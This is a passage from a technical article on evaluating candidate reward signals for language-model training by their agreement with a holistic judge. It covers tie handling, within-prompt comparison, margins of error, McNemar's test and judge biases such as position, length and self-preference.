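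Temperature is most useful as a condition to vary between tests. Using the same temperature for both outputs in a pair removes the lean caused by a temperature difference, and repeating the test at 0.7 and 1.0 shows whether a signal works only on erratic text. Very high settings can be misleading. Song and colleagues found that at 1.5, Llama-3-8B struggled with mathematics and code but still did fairly well on open-ended requests.

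Pairing the best and worst of several samples gives a wide quality gap without changing the decoding strategy. The gap can be large even for a single model. In Song and colleagues' tests, choosing among eight samples with a reward model lifted Llama-3-8B above GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K. But the top output scores highest partly because the judge overrates it, and the bottom one scores lowest partly because the judge underrates it, so the measured gap exaggerates the real one. The best and worst may also be the wrong pair to choose. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO's results best when the better output came from near the top of the range and the worse one from the middle. This is probably because PPO moves the policy towards high-scoring outputs, where the reward has to distinguish good outputs from very good ones.

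Public preference datasets contain many outputs from different models, so these are often free, and their variety can expose faults that one policy's samples would hide. But pairing them brings back the problem *V₀* describes, since a signal can agree with the judge simply by picking out the stronger model's outputs. Pairing a later checkpoint's outputs with an earlier one's has the same weakness, so it is better to pair outputs from the same checkpoint. Pairs from later checkpoints are the only ones in the table that show how well a signal works after the policy has changed, but the team has to pay for a training run to get them.

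### Why greedy–sampled pairs are still useful

Pairing a greedy output with a sampled one has two advantages. Both outputs come from the policy, so a signal can't score higher by detecting another model's style. The judge is also more likely to be right when the quality gap between the outputs is wide.

The second advantage can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed. Suppose one signal picks the better output 80% of the time and another 60%, and that their errors are independent of the judge's. If the judge is right on 90% of pairs, the signals agree with it on 74% and 58% of them, but if the judge is right on only 60%, they agree with it on 56% and 52%. The difference between the signals shrinks from 16 points to 4, so detecting it takes roughly sixteen times as many pairs.

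Some evidence suggests that judges find close pairs harder. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked language models which of two passages better answered a search query. They rarely preferred a bad passage to a good one, but they produced more ties as the gap narrowed. In about 75% of the tied pairs, the model chose a different passage when the order changed, and was more than 95% confident both times. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) studied the persuasiveness of arguments, where people agreed with one another only 56% of the time. The correlation between a language model's choices and the share of people who made the same choice was 0.49 overall and 0.66 for pairs with a large gap. It may have been higher for those pairs because people were more consistent on them. The model did no worse on close pairs when measured against individual annotators.

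Reward models fail differently on close pairs, by almost never declaring a tie. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Juan Sebastián Cabal and Robert Farah won the men's doubles together, so either name is a correct answer. One popular reward model gave them −15.4 and −19.3, and gave −18.8 to a player who hadn't won. It correctly ranked 83% of the pairs with one right and one wrong answer (counting only leads of more than three points), but treated just 25% of the pairs of equally good answers as equal. When such a model is the judge, many of its verdicts on similar samples are arbitrary, and a signal shouldn't lose credit for failing to match them.

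So low agreement on pairs of samples may be due to the judge, while high agreement on greedy–sampled pairs may be due to the decoding. A reasonable compromise is to draw several samples per prompt with the same settings and keep the pairs on which the judge has a clear preference, such as one that stays the same when the order is swapped or one with a large score gap. These pairs are less realistic than random ones, but both outputs are on-policy and the comparison avoids the bias from greedy decoding. Greedy–sampled pairs can still serve as a first filter on tasks where greedy decoding is known to be better, such as code. They are a poor choice for open-ended requests like AlpacaEval's, where the gap between greedy and sampled outputs is small, and for reasoning models that loop under greedy decoding.

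### Reporting agreement by pair type

The agreement rate for a mixed set of pairs depends heavily on the mixture. If a signal agrees with the judge on 75% of greedy–sampled pairs and 52% of pairs of samples, its overall rate is 73% when nine-tenths of the pairs are greedy–sampled and 54% when only one-tenth are. Each type of pair therefore needs its own row in the results table, with the number of prompts and pairs, the agreement rate, kappa, and the treatment of ties and margin of error covered in the next section.

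For pairs with two distinguishable sides, the row should also give the judge's and the signal's preference for each side, and the agreement rate separately for the pairs that each side won. In the earlier example, signal A agrees with the judge on 80% of the pairs that greedy won and 20% of the pairs that sampling won, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. Signal B agrees on 57% and 67%, which averages to 62%. This split is easier to explain than kappa and shows where the agreement comes from.

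Two further breakdowns can reuse the stored scores. One covers only pairs of similar length, say within 10%, and shows whether the signal and the judge still agree when length can't explain it. The other leaves out pairs in which either output loops or breaks off into nonsense. Signal C's agreement rate would fall from 70% to 50% on the remaining pairs, and its kappa from 0.29 to zero.

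## Computing the agreement rate and its uncertainty

Each row of a results table is computed from three counts. Among the pairs where the holistic judge preferred one output, let C be the number where the candidate signal scores that output higher, D the number where it scores the other output higher, and T the number where it scores both the same. If there are no ties, the agreement rate is C / (C + D) and the inconsistency is D / (C + D). If there are ties, the researcher has to decide how to count them, and that decision can change which candidate ranks first.

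### What a tie is worth

The table below applies three common rules to invented counts for three candidates on the same 100 pairs.

| Rule for ties | Agreement rate | Grammar errors (C = 38, D = 12, T = 50) | Factuality (C = 57, D = 23, T = 20) | Readability (C = 66, D = 34, T = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | C / (C + D) | **76%** | 71% | 66% |
| Count them half | (C + T/2) / (C + D + T) | 63% | **67%** | 66% |
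| Count them wrong | C / (C + D + T) | 38% | 57% | **66%** |

Each rule for handling ties gives a different reward signal the highest agreement rate. The error count ties most often, so its rate rises most when ties are dropped and falls most when they count as wrong.

Machine translation researchers met the same problem when they compared automatic quality metrics with human scores. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) illustrates it with six translations, four of which had equal human scores, so 6 of the 15 possible pairs were tied. One metric reproduced all six ties but got one untied pair wrong. Another ranked all nine untied pairs correctly but reproduced none of the ties. The second metric looks better if human ties are dropped (9 of 9 against 8 of 9), but the first looks much better if matching a human tie counts as correct (14 of 15 against 9 of 15).

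In real rankings, MaTESe, a metric with few possible scores, came 2nd, 4th or 16th depending on how ties were handled. Giving credit for ties can also mislead. In one test set, about 53% of the human comparisons were ties, so a metric that gave every translation the same score would have been right more than half the time.

Counting a signal's ties as wrong is a poor way to choose a reward, because it penalises rounding and rewards random noise. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) added random noise to GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4-based metric with coarse scores. The noise was too small to reorder any two different scores, so it could only break ties at random. On data without human ties, the noisy version would have ranked second among the metrics compared, and the original second to last.

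Dropping ties has the opposite fault, because ties are most common where the choice is hard. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) compared the scores of a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, with those of GPT-5 on 49 pairs of answers. The small model tied on 23 pairs and agreed with GPT-5 on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. But 18 of those 22 agreements were on pairs in which one answer was intentionally unhelpful. On the 29 pairs without such an answer, the small model tied 21 times and agreed with GPT-5 on only 4 of the other 8. Counting each tie as half an agreement gives 68.4% for the full set and 50% for those 29 pairs.

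Half credit for ties is the best default. It gives the same expected result as breaking every tie with a coin toss, so adding noise to a signal doesn't improve its score on average, and a signal that always ties gets 50%. *IdeaReward* (2026) and *IRPM* (2026), two works on reward models, both use it. The tie rate and the agreement rate with ties dropped should be reported too, because a signal that often ties but is usually right when it doesn't may still be useful when added to another reward.

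Some signals tie so often that the tie rate is the main finding. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026), success rate gave two systems identical scores in about 75% of comparisons. If the score comes from a language model, averaging repeated scores can reduce ties. *IRPM*'s reward model tied on 8.2% of pairs, and averaging eight sampled scores per output removed many of them.

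The judge can also rate two outputs as equal. Lai and colleagues dropped these ties, which is reasonable for testing whether a signal matches the judge's preferences. But a signal can score two outputs very differently even when the judge considers them equal, and training would then favor the higher-scoring one. *R²LR* (2026), a study of reward models for image editing, therefore reports two accuracies. One covers only pairs with a human preference, and the other also includes human ties, counting them as correct only if the model predicts a tie.

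The second number needs a threshold for signals that almost never give exactly equal scores. Deutsch and colleagues proposed treating any score gap below a threshold as a tie and choosing the threshold that gives each metric its best result. Perrella and colleagues found that this favours finely graded metrics, because their thresholds can match the number of human ties in the test data more closely.

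### Comparing outputs to the same prompt

Both outputs in a pair must answer the same prompt, as they do in ALaRM. Replacing the count with a correlation over all the stored scores would mix prompts together, so the result would also measure whether the signal and the judge agree about which prompts are easy.

Perrella and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a metric that predicts a translation's quality from the source text alone, so it can't tell a good translation of a text from a bad one. On Chinese–English data, it came in the fourth-best group of metrics, ahead of well-known metrics such as COMET, when they computed one correlation over all translations. When they compared only translations of the same source, it came last. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, found the same on English–German data, where a source-only metric ranked 13th of 26 on the pooled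 correlation but scored exactly zero within sources. Such a metric can do well on the pooled correlation because some texts are harder to translate, and it can learn to recognise them.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how much this can matter. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared those scores with reference scores supplied with the dataset. Across all answers, the correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept.

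Landesberg then used GPT-5's scores to choose one answer per prompt and calculated how much of the possible improvement this achieved:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

On a scale where random choice gives 0% and perfect choice gives 100%, GPT-5's scores reached 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. Choosing by these scores gave the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick from four.

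Much of the gap comes from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27. Coarse scoring also contributed to the gap. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and tied on 66.5% of pairs, so its agreement with the reference was 67.6% when ties were dropped but 55.2% when each tie counted as half an agreement.

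The pattern held for all five judges that Landesberg tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The reference scores are proxies for quality, but Landesberg found a similar result with objective labels. On 512 mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts, and recovery was about 30%.

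Asking the judge to compare two answers directly sometimes helped. On 7,000 pairs, it cut GPT-5's tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In a smaller test that required choosing the best of four answers, however, both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini did worse when comparing every pair than when scoring each answer separately.

Landesberg didn't train any models on these scores. But a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from a signal that only reflects how easy the prompt is, because every output in a group would get the same score.

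The agreement rate can overstate a signal's quality if too many pairs are easy, even when both answers in each pair come from the same prompt. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's agreement rate, excluding ties, rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, although its ability to separate the original four answers hadn't changed.

Dilanni and Deutsch propose a measure that, unlike the agreement rate, accounts for margins. It takes the difference between the two scores in each pair and correlates the signal's differences with the judge's, so it compares only outputs for the same prompt. In their data, a metric given the translation but not the source ranked 6th of 26 on a tie-aware agreement rate and 16th on the new measure, probably because it mostly detected minor style errors. A few extreme scores can distort the new measure, so it works better as a supplement to the agreement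 rate than as a replacement.

### The margin of error

An agreement rate from a sample of prompts would change somewhat with a different sample. If p is the agreement rate or the inconsistency and n is the number of independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 40% inconsistency, the margin is 6.8 percentage points with 200 pairs, 3.0 with 1,000 and 1.5 with 3,853, the size of ALaRM's question-answering set. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. If ties get half credit, the standard deviation of the pairs' scores (0, 0.5 or 1) replaces √(p(1 − p)) in the formula. When the sample is small and the rate is near 0% or 100%, the Wilson interval is more reliable than this formula. The Wilson interval for the 22 correct answers out of 26 in Sood's data is 66.5% to 93.8%.

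A related calculation gives the number of pairs needed to show that a signal does better than chance. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses n ≈ 2.63 / δ², where δ is the distance of the true rate from 50%. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Lee applied the formula to people choosing between two models, but the arithmetic is the same for a signal and a judge. A signal that truly agrees 60% of the time needs about 263 pairs, one at 56% needs 731, and one at 52% needs about 6,600. A test on 200 pairs can easily miss a weak but real signal, so an inconclusive result doesn't show that the signal is useless.

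These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, which is false when several pairs come from the same prompt. Suppose a team draws eight samples for each of 200 prompts and compares all 28 pairs per prompt. Treating the 5,600 pairs as independent gives a margin of 1.3 points at 40% inconsistency. If all the pairs from a prompt always gave the same result, the true margin would be 6.8 points, the same as for 200 independent pairs. If results from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 3.2 points. In a more extreme case, Sood formed 111,400 pairs from 480 answers and warned that a standard interval would greatly exaggerate their precision.

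Bootstrapping by prompt handles this without a separate formula. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement until the new sample has as many prompts as the original, keeps all the pairs for each prompt drawn, and recalculates the agreement rate. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Landesberg's intervals come from 1,000 such samples.

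### Comparing candidates on the same pairs

Two candidates usually score the same pairs, and checking whether their separate margins overlap wastes that information. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which one candidate agrees with the judge and the other doesn't. If b is the number on which only signal A agrees and c is the number on which only signal B agrees, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

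A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Both cases in the example below have 1,000 pairs, and A agrees with the judge on 62% of them and B on 59%.

| | A and B often make the same choice | A and B often differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the judge | 540 | 390 |
| Only A agrees | 80 | 230 |
| Only B agrees | 50 | 200 |
| Neither agrees | 330 | 180 |
| McNemar statistic | 6.9 | 2.1 |
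| p-value | 0.009 | 0.15 |

The same three-point lead is good evidence in the first case and weak evidence in the second. With an unpaired comparison, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.3 points, too wide to detect the lead in the first case.

A team that only needs to decide between A and B can use this test without paying people to judge every pair. Without ties, exactly one of the two signals agrees with the judge whenever the signals choose different outputs. The team can therefore score all the pairs with both signals first, then ask people to judge only those on which the signals differ. In the first case, that would be 130 pairs instead of 1,000. However, the resulting sample can't give either signal's overall agreement rate.

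Unlike McNemar's test, a paired bootstrap allows for half credit and for several pairs per prompt. It works like the bootstrap above, but it calculates both candidates' rates on each resampled set of prompts and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, the lead is significant.

### When there are many candidates

Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a useless one will do well by luck. A signal that chooses at random agrees with the judge on 50% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 5.6 percentage points for 80 pairs. The highest of 48 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best of 48 useless signals should agree with the judge about 62% of the time. If the researcher can also reverse each signal after seeing the data, for example by rewarding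 brevity instead of length, the expected best is about 64%. With 3,853 pairs instead of 80, the best of 48 would reach only about 52%.

These numbers are realistic. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled a bank of 48 existing text metrics and found that their own method for combining metrics stopped improving at around 80 human-labelled examples. One of their baselines runs every applicable metric and keeps the one that correlates best with human ratings on validation data. On their smallest dataset, 72 travel plans, the metric chosen this way had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the ratings in the test data. They warn that many weak predictors and few examples can produce spurious correlations.

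Real candidates aren't independent. Ten versions of an overlap score behave more like one or two signals than ten, so the inflation is smaller than the calculation suggests. But the winner's measured rate still tends to be too high, even when every candidate has some value, because luck helped it win.

The remedy is to measure the winner again on pairs that were not used to select it. These should come from new prompts, since new samples for the old prompts would share many of the same peculiarities. The direction, tie rule and any thresholds must be final before the second test, because each alternative a researcher tries on the data acts as another candidate. A team with 1,000 prompts might use 600 to choose and 400 to confirm, which leaves a margin of error of just under 5 percentage points on the final agreement rate.

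### Trivial baselines

A rate of 65% sounds respectable until a simple rule achieves the same. In BLEUBERI, a 2025 study of text overlap as a reward, a rule based only on length reached 65.1% agreement. Every results table should therefore include at least three baselines, scored on the same pairs with the same treatment of ties:

- **Prefer the longer output.** If the judge tends to choose shorter outputs, the baseline should prefer those instead.
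- **Prefer the greedy output.** This applies to greedy–sampled pairs, where its agreement rate is simply the judge's win rate for greedy decoding.
- **Prefer the output that the policy considers more probable.** Averaging the log-probability per token is better than adding it up, because the total falls with every extra token and so favours short outputs.

For tasks where an output has to be faithful to its input, a fourth baseline worth adding is a model that scores the output without seeing the prompt. Perrella and colleagues' version scored translations without the source text, yet ranked 10th of 33 in the 2023 results, above COMET. If such a model can do well on an evaluation, the evaluation mostly tests fluency.

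McNemar's test can also compare a candidate with a baseline. Suppose a factuality score agrees with the judge on 68% of 1,000 pairs and the length rule on 65%, and the two choose different outputs on 300 pairs. The judge then agreed with factuality on 165 of those and with length on 135. The test statistic is 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so these data don't establish that factuality is a better guide to the judge's preferences than length.

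A candidate can score below the greedy baseline and still be informative, as signal B in the earlier example would, so Cohen's kappa should be reported alongside these rates.

A baseline such as answer length can also enter a signal unnoticed, especially as a tie-breaker. Landesberg corrected the judges' scores with a model that took answer length into account. On average, this raised recovery by 2.6 points because it broke many ties, but it lowered agreement on untied pairs by 3.7 points. If a candidate signal includes a length term or uses length to break ties, the table should list the signal with and without that component.

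## When the judge is wrong or the signal only repeats it

Even a carefully calculated agreement rate depends on the judge's verdicts, and some of those are wrong. Random errors vary from one pair or run to the next and do little harm over thousands of pairs. Systematic errors, such as a preference for longer answers, are more dangerous because they favour any candidate signal with the same fault.

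### Position bias

When a language model compares two outputs, the order in which they appear often changes its verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Each judge compared every pair of summaries twice, once in each order. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

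The layout also affected which position the judge favoured. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries, and the second summary in both orders for 26% when the article came after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

Those summaries were hard to compare because they were close in length and content. Judges are steadier on easier material. *Reliability without Validity* found that swapping the order of the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. The overall lean towards one position on MT-Bench ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when given an identical prompt again,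 so repeating a comparison without swapping the order won't reveal this bias.

A judge that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned only 4 points towards one position on MT-Bench, but in the summary tests in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order of the summaries for 908 pairs. In 794 of those pairs, it picked whichever summary came second.

In an agreement test, the damage from position bias depends on how the researcher orders the outputs. If the order is random, the bias mostly adds random error. If the greedy output always comes first, a judge that favours the first position will appear to prefer greedy decoding. This effect could be large, since a panel of four older open models picked the first response in 78% of comparisons in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026).

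The usual remedy, which ALaRM's evaluation also used, is to keep a verdict only if the same output wins in both orders. This removes verdicts that simply follow position, but it also loses information. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55% of pairs had a different winner after the swap. Random error alone can't explain a rate above 50%, because if a judge picks output X with the same probability p in each order, independently, the winner changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. On some of the pairs that changed winner, the judges may have had a real but weaker preference, which the rule turns into a tie.

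Letting the judge declare a tie doesn't reliably make its verdicts less dependent on the order of the summaries. Zarei and colleagues found that the tie option made order-dependent verdicts more common in six of eight settings, because judges declared a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. Combining the option with a written analysis of each summary worked better, cutting order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65% when the judges compared summaries on one criterion at a time. But the judges then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, so a team using this method would need many more pairs.

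### Length bias

Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. They then made the summarising models revise their drafts until nearly all were within 10% of a target length. The average length gap between winner and loser fell from about 13 words to about one, and the longer summary then won 57% of the time.

*Reliability without Validity* reports almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. The gap may come from the task, since that paper used chat answers instead of summaries, or from the judging instructions. Neither correlation isolates bias, because a longer summary may be better if it includes more of the important facts. A team therefore needs to measure the effect on its own pairs,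 ideally against human verdicts.

If the judge overrates length, a reward for length can benefit directly. A completeness score can benefit too, because longer answers tend to contain more of the required information.

### Self-preference and familiar text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality justifies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 20 models on pairs of answers that two other language models had scored almost equally. The researchers calculated how often each model chose its own answer when the pair was shown in both orders, then subtracted the rate at which it chose a comparable answer by another model. The result ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured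 other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

Some of what earlier studies called self-preference was probably uncertainty. A model that can't solve a problem may also not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to choose the substitute, self-preference couldn't be the cause. Only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant after this correction.

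Telling a judge who wrote an answer can also affect the score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a response as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the source is an easy precaution.

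Ordinary self-preference matters little for greedy–sampled pairs, because the same model wrote both outputs. A judge's preference for text it finds predictable could matter more. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave models from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. The average token in a same-family response was also about twice as probable under the judge, and accounting for this difference shrank the measured family effect by 61%. Greedy outputs consist of the policy's most probable tokens, so a judge from the policy's own family may favour them partly for that reason. No study here tested that directly, and predictability doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own code even when all the outputs compared were highly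 predictable to them.

### Preference cycles

A judge that compares outputs two at a time can contradict itself by preferring output A to B, B to C, and C to A. A candidate signal that gives each output one score can match at most two of those three preferences, so such cycles limit how closely any such signal can agree with the judge.

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared four responses to each prompt and found cycles in 5.0% of sets judged by GPT-5.2 and 8.2% of those judged by DeepSeek-V3.2. Random choices would produce cycles in 62.5% of sets. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found cycles in 64% of sets on a coding benchmark and 38% on a mathematics benchmark. Much of the difference is probably because they used ten responses per question, which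 contain 120 groups of three that could form a cycle, while four responses contain only four.

Cycles become rare once a judge's order-dependent verdicts are excluded. Zarei and colleagues examined groups of three summaries where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. At most 1.7% of those groups contained a cycle.

Liu and colleagues put the responses in an order that fits most of the verdicts, then drop the verdicts that contradict that order. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. On Arena-Hard, a model trained on these rewards scored 52.9, compared with 52.0 for one trained on Elo ratings, a standard way to turn wins and losses into scores. Each figure varied by about a point, so the difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

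Removing cycles corrects only some random errors. A judge that always prefers the longer output never produces a cycle, because length puts the outputs in a consistent order. Reward models such as UltraRM, the judge in ALaRM, score each output separately, so they can't produce cycles and have no position bias. But they can still consistently overrate some qualities and underrate others.

### Why adding judges helps less than expected

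If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would soon outperform any one of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Independent judges have φ = 0, so nine of them count as nine votes. On pairs from RewardBench, φ was 0.44, which made the nine judges worth 1.99 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3.

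The panel picked the correct output in 92.7% of those pairs, and the best single judge did so in 95.5%. In a separate test on classifying how two sentences relate, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Hu and colleagues had better results with a panel of three small judges, which chose among ten answers from Qwen2-72B, a larger model. The panel's choices averaged 57.0 across five benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when Qwen2-72B was the only judge, with cycles removed in both cases. The three judges were about equally good on average, so combining them didn't weaken the influence of a much stronger one. That may explain why the panel helped here and not in Kohli's tests.

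A second judge or an additional reward signal is useful to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's. But the agreement test favors signals that resemble the first judge.

### How agreement can select a redundant signal

An exact copy of the judge would have zero inconsistency and rank first in any selection by agreement, but it would add no information to the reward. Adding the copy's score to the judge's would double every reward, and GRPO would cancel the doubling when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

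To correct the judge's mistakes, a signal has to disagree with it on the pairs where the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge picks the better output in 75% of pairs. A perfect signal would agree with it on 75%, so selecting by agreement could favor a much worse signal that shares the judge's errors.

The example below compares two signals on 200 pairs. The redundant signal is right on 75% of pairs but shares most of the judge's errors. The independent signal is right on only 70%, but its errors are unrelated to the judge's.

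| Of 200 pairs | Redundant signal | Independent signal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and signal both right | 140 | 105 |
| Only the judge right | 10 | 45 |
| Only the signal right | 10 | 35 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 15 |
| **Agreement rate** | **90%** | **60%** |
| Share right when the two agree | 78% | 87.5% |
| Share of the judge's 50 errors that the signal gets right | 20% | 70% |

Selection by agreement favors the redundant signal, which agrees with the judge 30 percentage points more often than the independent signal does. But the redundant signal's agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. The judge alone is right 75% of the time, and this rises to only 78% when the redundant signal agrees, compared with 87.5% when the independent signal agrees. By Kohli's formula, the judge and the redundant signal together are worth 1.15 votes, compared with two for the judge and the independent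 signal.

The independent signal improves the reward only if the two scores are combined sensibly. Where they disagree, the judge is right on 45 pairs and the signal on 35, so letting the signal settle every disagreement would lower accuracy from 75% to 70%. The gain comes from pairs on which the judge's scores are close.

Suppose the judge is right on 95% of the pairs where its scores are far apart and 55% of those where they are close, with half the pairs in each group, so its overall accuracy is still 75%. If the independent signal is right on 70% of both groups and is used only for the close pairs, accuracy rises to 82.5%. If the redundant signal is right on the same close pairs as the judge, using it there leaves accuracy at 75%. A weighted sum can work roughly like this, because a small difference in the second score changes the order only when the judge's scores are close.

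A signal that works very differently from the judge is more likely to make different errors. This is one reason to consider even a crude score, such as text overlap, alongside a reward model.

### ALaRM's results with each candidate

Lai and colleagues trained a separate model with each candidate signal, including those their agreement test had rejected. Every model used ALaRM's full reward, so each signal supplemented UltraRM's score rather than replacing it. They compared the models trained for the same task, using either UltraRM or GPT-3.5 to choose the winners. The table gives each model's average win rate against the other three and its variation across seeds. Length was a candidate in the selection test only for question answering, but the team trained with it on both tasks.

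| Task | Signal added to the holistic reward | Win rate by UltraRM | Win rate by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | **Factuality** (selected) | 51.9 ± 1.7% | 54.7 ± 0.7% |
| Question answering | Length | 51.7 ± 0.2% | 44.8 ± 1.3% |
| Question answering | Completeness | 49.5 ± 0.8% | 45.0 ± 1.5% |
| Question answering | Relevance | 46.9 ± 0.7% | 55.4 ± 1.1% |
| Translation | **Grammar** (selected) | 51.6 ± 0.6% | 50.6 ± 1.6% |
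| Translation | Length | 49.7 ± 0.3% | 50.1 ± 1.8% |
| Translation | Readability | 49.5 ± 0.4% | 50.6 ± 1.1% |
| Translation | Language confidence | 49.2 ± 0.5% | 48.7 ± 1.3% |

In question answering, factuality ranked first by UltraRM's scores, as the agreement test would suggest. But UltraRM had also selected the signal and supplied most of the training reward, so this result only weakly supports the test. Relevance ranked first by GPT-3.5's verdicts, although UltraRM had ranked it last.

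The relevance model had only a small lead over the factuality model. When GPT-3.5 compared the two directly, the relevance model won 51.1% of the time, give or take a point. Both clearly beat the length and completeness models, winning 57% to 59% of comparisons. The test therefore rejected two signals that GPT-3.5 also ranked low, but it rejected factuality too, which worked about as well as relevance.

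The two evaluators disagreed most about length and relevance. UltraRM preferred the length model to the relevance model in 53.6% of comparisons, while GPT-3.5 preferred the relevance model in 57.0%. This would make sense if UltraRM overrates long answers and underrates relevance. In that case, relevance would resemble the independent signal in the example, and its agreement with the judge would be low partly because it corrects the judge's errors.

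Lai and colleagues give a similar explanation. They attribute the conflict to "biases and flaws in the holistic reward", such as consistently overlooking or overvaluing certain aspects, and treat the problem as outside the scope of their paper. But it matters for their selection method, which relies on that reward. GPT-3.5 also has biases, and its verdicts could instead be the ones at fault. Without human verdicts on the same answers, we can't tell from the results which evaluator was more accurate.

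The translation results are also inconclusive. All four GPT-3.5 averages were within two points of one another, about as much as results varied across seeds. Grammar and readability tied at 50.6%, and grammar led only in UltraRM's scores.

### When selecting by agreement is reasonable

The redundancy problem depends on errors that the signal and the judge share. If their errors are independent, agreement ranks the candidates correctly. With j as the judge's accuracy and a as the signal's, the expected agreement rate is

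½ + 2(j − ½)(a − ½)

This rises with a as long as the judge does better than chance.

High agreement also limits how inaccurate a signal can be, even if its errors are related to the judge's. If the judge is right on 75% of pairs and agrees with a signal on 90%, the signal must be right on at least 65%. With only 60% agreement, its accuracy could be as low as 35%. A cautious team might therefore accept a signal that partly repeats the judge to avoid a harmful reward.

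When the judge is very accurate, most of its disagreements with a signal are the signal's mistakes. If exactly one output in each pair is better, one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree, and the more accurate one is right more often. If the judge is right on 95% of pairs and an independent signal on 70%, the signal is wrong in 89% of their disagreements. If the judge is right on only 75%, the signal is wrong in 56%. This supports Lai and colleagues' decision to discard conflicting signals, provided the judge is accurate. A signal that often disagrees with a good judge will lower the reward of many outputs that deserve a high one.

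A judge's accuracy depends on the task, as the earlier results on mathematics and code showed. In *Reliability without Validity*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B matched human preferences in 85% and 84% of pairs on MT-Bench, respectively, but picked the correct answer in 96% and 66% of pairs on JudgeBench. A team that used Llama 3.3 70B on problems like JudgeBench's would have little reason to treat its verdicts as corrections to a decent reward signal.

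### Telling a correction from a mistake

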